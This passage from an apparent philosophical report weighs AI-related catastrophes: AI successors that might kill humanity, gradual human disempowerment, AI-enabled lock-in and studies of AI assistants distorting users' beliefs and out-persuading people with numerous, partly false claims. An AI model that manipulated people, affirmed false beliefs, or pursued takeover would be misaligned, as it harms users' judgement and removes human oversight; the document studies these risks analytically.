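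The deaths of people now alive should be considered separately, since a good future for others does not compensate the dead. But simply counting these deaths strengthens the case for building. The expected share of living people killed is 0.15 × 95, or 14.25 per cent, if humanity pauses, and 10 per cent if it builds. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.14 billion deaths compared with 800 million.

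To reverse this conclusion, one must treat some deaths as worse than others. If we count only deaths, pausing is better when being killed by machines that others built despite knowing the risk is more than about 1.4 times as bad as being killed in a war. Someone could defend that weighting by arguing that the builders would be gambling with the lives of billions who never agreed to it, but leaders who start nuclear wars do the same. A stronger objection is that nobody may gamble with other people's lives in this way, whatever the expected result. Someone who believes this will refuse to build even if pausing leads to more deaths.

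The wager compares two dangers, so it cannot show that either outcome is acceptable, whichever button is better. Pressman says that deliberately bringing about the murderous succession would be an atrocity and a deep betrayal of humanity. He also warns against letting successors off lightly because the universe is so large that even a small fraction of its value is an enormous number. He argues that conscious successors would make a terrible outcome much less bad, which may be true even though the outcome remains a catastrophe.

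### One experience for ever

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, meaning that it has many components and losing just one could make the future worthless. In his best example, a mind has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. It would be conscious throughout and would enjoy every repetition.

In another of his examples, a mind values feelings but not the things those feelings are normally about. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found love or helped a friend, but has done none of these. In *Losing the Future*, he and Soares imagine galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible. They call this a probable tragedy compared with the varied lives that could have existed.

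A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good, can deny that the endlessly repeating mind is a tragedy. On this view, boredom is bad because it is unpleasant, and these minds are never bored. Many people find this position hard to accept, but it is consistent. It still doesn't support the view that continued consciousness is enough, because even hedonism, the theory of value most favourable to these minds, requires their experiences to be good. A universe of conscious misery would also preserve consciousness, and a hedonist would think it the worst outcome of all.

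Pressman doubts that AI successors would end up like this. Programs that generate text one word at a time can get stuck repeating a word, and any AI that acts over long periods needs some mechanism to break out of such loops. He thinks boredom may be roughly that mechanism. Yudkowsky would answer that most goals require limited exploration, after which it is better to keep using the best option found. An AI can avoid getting stuck and still not value novelty once it has achieved its goal.

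They disagree about how likely the repeating mind is, which matters a lot in deciding how far to trust conscious successors. But they agree that such a future would have lost most of what was worth having, so the view fails even if the repeating mind is unlikely.

### The people who die

Conscious successors might take over by killing everyone, or they might slowly become more numerous while humans chose to have fewer children. The view cannot distinguish between these outcomes, because conscious life continues in both. Yet if AI murdered eight billion people, that would be a catastrophe whatever culture machines later created. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a future in which conscious AIs kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation with its own art. They say it would be "less tragic" than a wasteland, but they still call the killing an atrocity.

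An advocate might reply that conscious machines would be less likely to kill anyone. VanRullen discusses the idea that a being needs experiences of its own to feel empathy, and that making AI conscious might therefore make it safer. He adds that consciousness would not be enough for empathy towards humans, which might also require something like a human body or the ability to model other minds. History supports him, since humans are conscious and have still committed massacres.

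The killing is also evidence of the successors' character. A species that exterminated its creators to use their planet may treat its own weaker members no better. That makes Pressman's 70 per cent harder to believe for murderous successors than for peaceful ones.

### Attachment to humanity

None of these objections applies to case 2, in which the last humans die of old age and the machines' lives go very well. Yudkowsky would not object to the absence of humans in itself, since he says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, provided their values had developed from human ones.

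Other philosophers think that continued conscious life would not be enough. Samuel Scheffler argues that people do not value things only as examples of a general type. To value a friendship, a tradition or a language is partly to want that very thing to last, and many people value humanity in this way. Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for language, reasoning, morality and art, and that the right response is to sustain it. He thinks that anyone who would replace humanity with something slightly better, just to have more value of this kind, misunderstands what it is to value something, as does anyone who would swap a friend for someone more amusing.

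Defenders of AI successors tend to call it parochial to see the replacement of humans as a catastrophe. Pressman points out that people in the year 1500 would find today's societies strange and offensive, and that humanity's descendants will drift away from present values whatever their bodies are made of. Few people think it a catastrophe that children replace their parents and live differently. If that is acceptable across 20 generations of humans, defenders can ask why it would be a disaster for one generation to be made of silicon.

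The comparison works best where the change is gradual and the inheritance is real. Each human generation brings up the next, hands over its institutions and lives alongside it for decades. Machines would stand in a fairly similar relation to humans if they grew up among people, learned their songs and thought of them as ancestors, but not if they were merely conscious. Pressman seems to agree, since he approvingly quotes the remark that anything that wants to count as his descendant had better regard him as its ancestor.

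Someone can be attached to humanity without thinking that machine lives are worth less, just as a woman can grieve when her language dies out without thinking that the language that replaced it is inferior. But the strength of her grief does not determine how large the loss is, and people differ greatly in how much they care about humanity as opposed to the particular people they know. The attachment argument makes it reasonable to regard the end of humanity as a loss even if the successors flourish, but it is less clear that it makes every such ending a catastrophe.

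### Nobody can yet check

The objections so far grant that people could know whether their successors were conscious, but at present they couldn't. VanRullen explains that several scientific theories of consciousness would permit it in a machine. Global workspace theory requires that selected information become available throughout a system, and higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. Integrated information theory, by contrast, rules out consciousness in neural networks that run on conventional chips. VanRullen doubts that current systems are conscious, because they lack the links between words, senses and actions that give human concepts their meaning, but he says that this rests on unproven assumptions.

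In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. One version of this argument appeals to autopoiesis, the way living things continually regenerate their own material parts. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that an AI system could have a minimal form of autopoiesis, and that he sees no reason why consciousness should require it.

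Asking the machines whether they are conscious would not help. Developers train AI to imitate people, and people say they are conscious, so an AI may say so too, whether or not it is true. In cases 1 and 2, the machines talk about their hopes and worries in exactly the same way.

This affects even someone who accepts the rest of the view. If successors are worth 70 when conscious and nothing otherwise, and they have Pressman's 80 per cent chance of being conscious, their expected value falls to 56. In his wager, the expected loss from building them then rises from 3 to 4.4. This change is modest, but people who find Seth persuasive would put the probability far below 80 per cent.

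The two possible mistakes also differ in that only one leaves anyone able to correct it. If people wrongly deny that machines are conscious, they may treat the machines terribly, which *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a potential moral catastrophe, but there will still be people who can learn better. If people wrongly believe that machines are conscious and let them inherit the world, the result is case 1, in which nobody will ever feel that anything is missing. This is a good reason not to hand over the future while the science is unsettled, though Pressman would say that the harm from waiting depends on what else might go wrong in the meantime.

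### Cases 1 and 2

Case 1 is a catastrophe on almost any further-loss view of extinction. Someone who holds an equivalence view could accept it, since the last humans died peacefully. Everyone else would see a civilisation with nobody to enjoy what it produces, and would have no reason to be glad that intelligent activity continues.

Case 2 is much better. Its inhabitants can be happy, remember the dead and take moral responsibility for what they do, which makes up for several of the losses that philosophers associate with extinction. It counts as an existential catastrophe under the working definition only because that definition includes all human extinction. Whether it is also a civilisational catastrophe depends on how much of human culture the machines kept, which the case does not specify. If they took over human languages, arts and unfinished projects and continued them in their own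 way, human civilisation has passed to them, and the loss is real but not clearly catastrophic. If they kept none of it, a whole civilisation has ended, and the success of another in the same place does not undo that, just as a prosperous colony does not undo the destruction of the people who lived there before.

So case 2 can be defended, but only because its machines live well, harmed nobody on the way and may have inherited something worth keeping. Without those features, conscious life could still continue, but as murderers, drudges or a mind that replays one pleasant moment for ever.

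## The view that lasting human influence over an open future is enough

The most demanding of the three views holds that civilisation has avoided catastrophe as long as people survive, keep real influence over how the world is run, and can still change course. It asks for more than survival and consciousness because a world where AI has killed nobody and conscious beings abound can still be tyrannical or wretched. A permanent tyranny fails this standard because most people in it have no influence. Case 3 also fails because its comfortable inhabitants cannot change anything that matters.

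Like the survival view, this one is worth testing only in a stricter version, which also requires that there be no mass death or material ruin. That version claims that nothing else can go wrong on the scale of a civilisation while people keep their influence and their future stays open.

### What the view asks for

One way to reach the view is to start from a list of catastrophes and turn it round. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential endpoints:

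- every human being is dead;
- humanity has permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term direction, along with any realistic means of regaining it.

They write the existential event E as the union of the three:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

An existential catastrophe happens if any of the three outcomes does, so humanity must avoid all three to prevent one. Anyone who accepts the list as complete must also accept that there is no existential catastrophe if people have survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful influence, or can still regain whichever they lack.

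Avoiding all three endpoints is harder than avoiding any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The chance would be 90 per cent if they always occurred together and 70 per cent if no two ever did. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply multiplying the probabilities, because the same failure could cause more than one endpoint.

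The guarantee depends on which outcomes the list includes. Sienicki and Sienicki call their three dimensions an analytical choice, and they don't claim that every world that avoids the endpoints is good. A free and capable humanity might still waste most of its potential through folly. The list also leaves out disasters from which civilisation recovers.

On their account, people need to be able in practice, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They need not supervise every machine or understand how it works. A country that lets AI run its power grid has lost nothing essential if it can take back control. But a parliament that still votes on every law may lose its influence, despite keeping its authority, if it has no way to check or replace the AI advice it votes on.

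In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a strategy for humanity that gives these conditions a purpose. His first step is to reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The risk has to stay low because small risks add up. If it were one in a thousand every century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand centuries. Once safe, people could take their time over a "long reflection", debating what a good future is before doing anything irrevocable.

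In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, who has promoted the long reflection with Ord, treats it as one version of a broader idea. A viatopia is a stage from which a society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, and people can aim for it before they know what that future would be like. He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which he thinks would look abhorrent to wiser descendants, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill suggests that societies can likewise pursue things that are useful whatever they later aim for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

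MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes keeping many futures possible, but also people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and public debate in which better arguments win over time. He does not say that influence over an open future is enough. He adds conditions about how people use that influence, presumably because a society can keep its options open indefinitely and still choose badly.

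### The argument from error correction

Why might someone think that influence and openness are enough without those additions? The best answer is an argument from error correction. It starts from the fact that every society has serious flaws, some of which nobody has yet recognised, and says that none of them need be a catastrophe as long as four things are true:

1. People can notice the flaw.
2. Once they have noticed it, they want to repair it.
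3. They are able to repair it.
4. What the flaw has destroyed can be restored.

If this holds for every flaw, each mistake and its damage are temporary. The argument has a precedent in Karl Popper, who thought the important question about a political system was whether citizens could remove bad rulers without bloodshed, not who ought to rule.

The protection of the ozone layer is a good example of this process. Scientists discovered that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying the layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is slowly recovering. None of this required knowing what a perfect society looks like. Much of the argument's appeal is that people who disagree deeply about the good life can still agree to keep the means of correcting whatever turns out to be wrong.

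It took centuries for enough people to see slavery as wrong and want to end it, and abolition did not give back the lives people had spent in slavery. So even a society that always corrects its errors eventually might correct them too late to avoid a civilisational catastrophe.

Influence over an open future gives people only the ability to repair things. They may still fail to notice a flaw, not want to fix it, or be unable to restore what it destroyed. In case 4, AI has shaped what people want. In case 5, people never notice the suffering they cause. In case 6, it is doubtful whether anyone could bring back a way of life once it had lost its point. Later sections test the argument against these cases. The ability to repair things is also less secure than it looks, because people could lose it without anyone seizing power.

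### How people could lose their influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that modern societies serve people fairly well partly because they need human participation. People steer society deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. They also have less visible influence because economies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. Nobody has seen what happens to a society that no longer needs people in these ways.

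Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI systems can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to companies that don't. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. People who expect their profession to vanish will also stop training for it, which will increase the need to replace them. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, people will then have less to spend, and strikes will no longer threaten employers.

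The same thing can happen to the state. Governments have extended education and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies two generations later. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes on AI profits and used machines as officials and police would have much less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

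Culture is a less obvious case. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, an idea might spread however much it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small precedent in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared conversations with Sydney online, the conversations ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can make unrelated models behave the same way. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

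This is more serious because AI could also weaken people's ability to use one part of society to repair another. Voters can make governments protect wages, and a free press can expose both governments and companies. But companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws will bring them more profit. A state that uses AI to influence culture can also make it harder for citizens to organise. People could therefore lose their economic, political and cultural influence at about the same time, with each loss making the others harder to reverse. No AI system has to plan this, and each company or ministry involved may have a sensible reason for what it does.

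Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses have outbid them for land and energy. Case 3 is a version of relative disempowerment, extended to government and made permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an "enormous loss of human potential" when they discuss the economy, but they say only that its cultural form is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

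The argument's weakest point is probably the claim that states treat people well because they need them. Norway draws a large income from oil and remains a democracy, and most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners whose work they no longer need. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run ministries and serve in the police. Several Gulf monarchies also depend on oil income and give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Good institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, but nobody has tested whether they would survive if governments no longer needed any human help.

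An optimist might add that people with obedient AI advisers could ask them how to stop the process. The advice would help a great deal, but it wouldn't be enough if any company or country that followed it alone would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is insufficient, and say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

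### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

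One of the 24 risks was the loss of human agency and autonomy, which was not among the five that the panel judged most severe. Even assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The loss of agency was between 5 and 10 per cent, since only five other risks stayed above 10 per cent.

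This is not the chance of case 3. The study's definition of the risk covers people handing over key decisions to AI, but also people merely feeling disempowered or their minds growing weaker from lack of use. The scale had columns for deaths, money, rights and democratic norms, among others, but none for humanity's influence over its own direction. Five years is also a short time for a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster at each level of the scale than a slow social change. One expert who expected the loss of agency to be neglected thought people might have to act within those five years to prevent the worst outcomes, even if those came later.

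The experts gave higher probabilities to a related risk, the centralisation of power, in which those who own or control AI gain wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. They put the chance of catastrophe from it at 18 per cent if present practices continue and 11 per cent with precautions. Centralisation can also be a loss of collective agency. These figures are the opinions of people who chose to take part in a survey about AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do.

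Large companies say very little publicly about either danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that four acknowledged the loss of human agency as a risk and none acknowledged the centralisation of power. Companies may have worries they don't publish, and the sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed. Still, a process that depends on thousands of separate business decisions is harder to notice when hardly any of the businesses mention it.

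### How a future could be locked in

Gradual disempowerment might be reversible for a long time. It becomes an existential catastrophe when people can no longer undo it, and AI could make permanent disempowerment possible in ways no earlier technology has.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would allow an institution to preserve and competently pursue a detailed set of goals for millions of years, perhaps far longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors understand the founding rules differently, whereas an AI system can be copied exactly and its copies can check one another.

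Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five copies about once in 100,000. If the copies are in different places, a fire or an earthquake won't destroy them all. The institution could also keep backups of AI systems that understood what its founders meant, and consult these systems in new situations that the written rules don't cover.

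The arithmetic depends on copies failing independently, but every copy will share the original's mistakes and any weakness an opponent discovers. Exact copying may therefore preserve a regime's errors along with its goals, and some of those errors might bring it down. People living under such a regime cannot count on that, however, especially if machines also do its policing.

Space could make a division of power equally durable, a possibility MacAskill considers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The nearest other star is more than four light years away, so an attacking fleet would have a very long journey, while the defenders could draw on the energy and materials of a whole star system. If defence is much easier than attack at such distances, whoever settles a star system first may keep it for as long as they like. The distribution of most of the universe's resources would then depend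 on who was powerful during a fairly short period of settlement. Nobody knows whether defence would have this advantage against weapons that do not yet exist.

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone enforcing them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues studied a loop in which AI models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and later models learn from what those people then write. In their mathematical model, people combine their own evidence with the opinion of an AI system that has learned from them. If the people and the AI system give enough weight to each other's opinions, people treat their own opinions, repeated by the AI, as new evidence, and the group can become more and more certain of something false.

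Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models and looked for signs of it in a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found sudden and lasting drops in the variety of ideas in these conversations after OpenAI introduced new versions of the model. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a new version may attract different users or be useful for different tasks. A narrower range of ideas also falls far short of a society losing the ability to change its beliefs. The study gives some reason to look for the feedback loop, but very little reason to think it has already locked anything in.

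Some things are worth locking in. Few people would object to a permanent end to slavery, and MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An "open" future therefore has to mean one in which people can still correct serious mistakes, not one in which everything remains possible, including a return to tyranny. To keep the future open in this sense, people must decide which safeguards to protect even from their own later decisions.

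### Losing an open future to competition

A future with no lock-in at all brings another danger, which is that competition could eliminate good things. Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution described uploads competing until no conscious being was left, and the same argument applies to good things other than consciousness. Suppose some beings spend part of their time and resources on friendship, art or play, while others put everything into growth. If nobody restrains the second group, it will come to own nearly everything.

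Even a small difference in growth rates can eventually leave one group with almost none of the wealth. Two groups might start out equally rich. One reinvests all it can and grows by 3 per cent a year. The other spends a little more on living well and grows by 2.7 per cent. After 1,000 years the second group has about 5 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 2,000 years about 0.3 per cent. No law has stopped it from catching up, and it could give up the extra spending at any time.

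In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive this kind of contest against rivals he compares to locusts, which care only about consuming resources and spreading. One hopeful answer is that good people could copy the locusts' strategy, saving and expanding as fast as anyone else until the race is over, and then enjoy the results. This works best for someone who wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind when it happens. It works badly for people who value raising their children gently or leaving a forest alone, because they would have to give up these things during the race, which might last a very long time.

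A shrinking share is not necessarily a disaster. In the example, the slower group still becomes far richer than it began, and it may be content to own a small part of an enormous economy. It is in danger if resources run short, or if the faster group becomes strong enough to take what it wants. The slower group can then keep its way of life only if the others agree to leave it alone.

Bostrom thought the only sure way to control such competition was what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or something less familiar. It could tax or forbid the most ruthless forms of growth without a rival gaining by allowing them. But an authority powerful enough to do this everywhere could also impose a permanent tyranny. People who want to keep the future open therefore need enough common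 control to prevent a destructive race, while keeping the power to change or remove the authority that exercises it.

These examples show that the absence of lock-in alone is not enough. They are a weaker objection to the full view, which also requires lasting human influence. If everyone can see where a race is leading and nobody can stop it, people do not really direct their society, even though each of them is free. A defender can reasonably say that influence includes the ability to act together. This reading makes the condition much harder to meet, since people today often fail to act together on problems they all recognise.

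### Powerless but well treated

A different objection is that the view protects something people do not need. The economist Robin Hanson comes close to saying this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argues that people choosing a foreign country to retire to would want friends nearby, low prices and protection from crime, and would care much less whether the inhabitants shared their values. Hanson thinks people should judge future machines in the same way, by whether they obey a law that also protects humans. The machines would have a reason to obey it, because they would need the law to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing anybody would put it at risk.

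On this account, the people in case 3 are like well-off pensioners who no longer run anything but are safe and can live as they please. Many people today would happily give up what little influence they have over world affairs for good health and plenty of free time.

Kulveit and colleagues largely answer this argument by pointing out that states have often seized property and revoked rights. Such regimes still needed people, which limited how badly they could treat them without collapsing. Pensioners have further protection because they vote, they have younger relatives, and the people who might rob them expect to grow old themselves. None of this would apply to machines that never retire and have no human relatives. Machines might well keep strict laws among themselves but deny humans the protection of those laws, as many human societies have done with slaves and foreigners.

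The reply shows that powerless people are in danger, but Hanson's supporter can suppose that the harm never happens and the AI systems keep everyone healthy and content for ever. Anyone who thinks that only the quality of experience matters will then see no loss, unless the AI systems' plans leave out some far better life that people could have had.

Most people value self-government for more than its results. In 1905 the British politician Henry Campbell-Bannerman said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Colonised peoples who demanded independence generally agreed, and proof that foreign officials ran the railways better would not have satisfied them. A person can sensibly hand over decisions to a doctor or a trustee, but it is different when a whole species can never again decide anything about its common future, and every later generation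 is born into an arrangement it did not choose and cannot leave.

The theory behind the view does not settle case 3. Lasting influence could be enough to avoid a catastrophe without being necessary, so the lack of influence in case 3 doesn't prove that one has occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment in their list of endpoints, but even they say that it counts as existential only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, and that deciding this requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter.

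On balance, case 3 should be judged an existential catastrophe, though a much gentler one than extinction or the permanent tyranny. Its people have permanently lost the power to govern themselves and to correct their AI rulers' mistakes, and directing its own history is a large part of what humanity could have achieved. A hedonist can consistently disagree. The verdict also depends heavily on the words "now or later" in the description of the case. If people had handed the same powers to the same AI systems but could still take them back, they would have made a risky choice but not yet suffered a catastrophe.

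## Whether people who still choose are still governing themselves

The error-correction argument works only if people can notice what is wrong and want to fix it. That is in doubt in case 4, where people keep every formal power but AI has shaped what they want.

Suppose a country like theirs votes every ten years on whether to keep the AI tutors that teach its children. The count is honest, nobody threatens the voters, and nine in ten always vote to keep the tutors. Perhaps the tutors are excellent. But the voters might give the same answer about bad tutors, for any of these reasons:

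- the tutors taught the voters, as children, to admire whatever the tutors do;
- there have been no human teachers for 30 years, and the voters have stopped wanting what they cannot have;
- the voters care about good teaching but no longer know enough about it to recognise it.

These are examples of value corruption, adaptive preferences and deskilling, and each needs a different remedy. Voters whom the tutors have persuaded need to hear from somebody else. Voters who have given up on human teachers need human teachers to choose from, and voters who cannot judge teaching need practice at judging it.

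### How a helpful AI could corrupt people's values

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asks how to stop AI systems that are trying to help people from accidentally corrupting their values. Accidental corruption is harder to guard against than a government or company using AI to plant opinions, because nobody involved means any harm.

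Dai sees no reason to think human judgement is free of faults like those of machine learning systems. A system that reads road signs reliably in the conditions it was trained on may fail in heavy snow, and someone who searches for its weak points may find a sticker that makes it misread a stop sign. Human judgement also developed under particular conditions, and an AI that gives people new powers and options could take them out of those conditions faster than their morality can develop.

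Suppose a woman could make a thousand conscious copies of herself the day before an election. Letting every copy vote would allow rich people to buy elections, but letting none vote would disenfranchise a thousand adults who have done nothing wrong. Most people have no settled view about this, so their answer may depend on how the question is worded. Once they have built institutions on that answer, their children will grow up thinking it obvious.

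A helpful AI might also find people's weak points without anyone intending it to. A system that tries thousands of variations to learn what a person likes best searches in much the same way as someone attacking the road-sign reader. It may find something she truly enjoys, but it may also find entertainment she cannot put down or a wrong argument she cannot resist. The data will look the same in each case because she chooses the result every time.

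Dai's argument relies on an analogy, and new situations do not always corrupt people. Printing, city life and contraception all raised new moral questions, and many of the changes that followed, such as greater freedom for women, now look like improvements. But people had generations to argue about those changes and see how other people's experiments turned out. The danger Dai describes would be much smaller if AI sped up people's thinking as much as it sped up their inventing, though they would then have to trust its help with the thinking.

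### What people hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI assistants already weaken people's judgement. They distinguish three ways this can happen, using the example of a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. She might know the facts but, under pressure in the conversation, decide against her real values that economic needs matter more than the forest. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but let the assistant write her a public comment that does not express them, and submit it.

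Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical example, a user suspected a plot against him and Claude told him he was right. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases were included, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent for those about software development.

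These figures measure risk. Clear signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues regard both percentages as lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Users' later reactions bear on the error-correction argument. Some who had sent partners or relatives a message drafted by Claude regretted it at once, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most who had adopted false beliefs kept them. The same pattern appeared in ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief, and less often than average to those in which they had acted against their values. People noticed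 when an action felt wrong or turned out badly, but they had no such signal when a belief was false.

A company that trained its AI on these ratings might therefore reward it for misleading people. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training, and found that it did little to increase or reduce such behaviour.

The study does not compare Claude's effect with what people would have done without it. Someone who asks Claude whether she was wrong to shout at her husband might otherwise have asked her sister, whose advice could have been worse. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show how one person changes over months. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic. A Claude model rated the conversations, although its ratings were within one level of severity of human ratings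 more than 95 per cent of the time.

### How well AI persuades

Experiments can show how much a conversation changes what people think, because they include a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

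The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw what it would have said in their place, and tried again. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

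| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

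The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

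When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

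The participants were paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers, whereas the tutors in case 4 would know each child for years. It isn't clear how much that would help the tutors persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personal tailoring. One study found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were considerably more persuasive, but an earlier one by Hackenburg's group found only small effects. Trust built over a childhood may matter more than tailoring, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

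### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person's situation allows. The fox's wants change without his noticing, and Elster contrasted this with deliberate self-training, as when a Stoic resolves to stop caring about wealth.

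This could happen to someone who keeps all her rights. Suppose Gwen's town lets residents propose layouts for new streets. She loves this and rates it 9 out of 10, while she rates gardening 6. Then an AI planner starts submitting better proposals than anyone else's, and the residents choose them every time. Gwen is still allowed to submit her own, but there is no point, so she spends her evenings in the garden and misses planning. Five years later, she says she never cared much for planning and rates it 4. She still rates gardening 6, but it is now her favourite activity.

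A survey would accurately record that a frustrated woman had become satisfied, but she was satisfied because she had stopped wanting what she did not get. If the town voted on whether to restrict the AI planner, she would probably vote no, because she could no longer see what she would gain.

Gwen might instead have discovered that she really found planning dull. One way to find out, which Elster discussed, is to give the option back. If the town switched off the AI planner for two years and her old enthusiasm returned, her dislike of planning was probably an adaptation to losing the option. If she tried planning again and was bored, she had learned that she doesn't enjoy it.

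The economist Amartya Sen used adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. People in lasting poverty often learn to want little and to enjoy small mercies, so measuring satisfaction understates their poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but were not angry about it. They became much more discontented after a government programme taught them about their situation, so the programme harmed them if satisfaction is the only measure.

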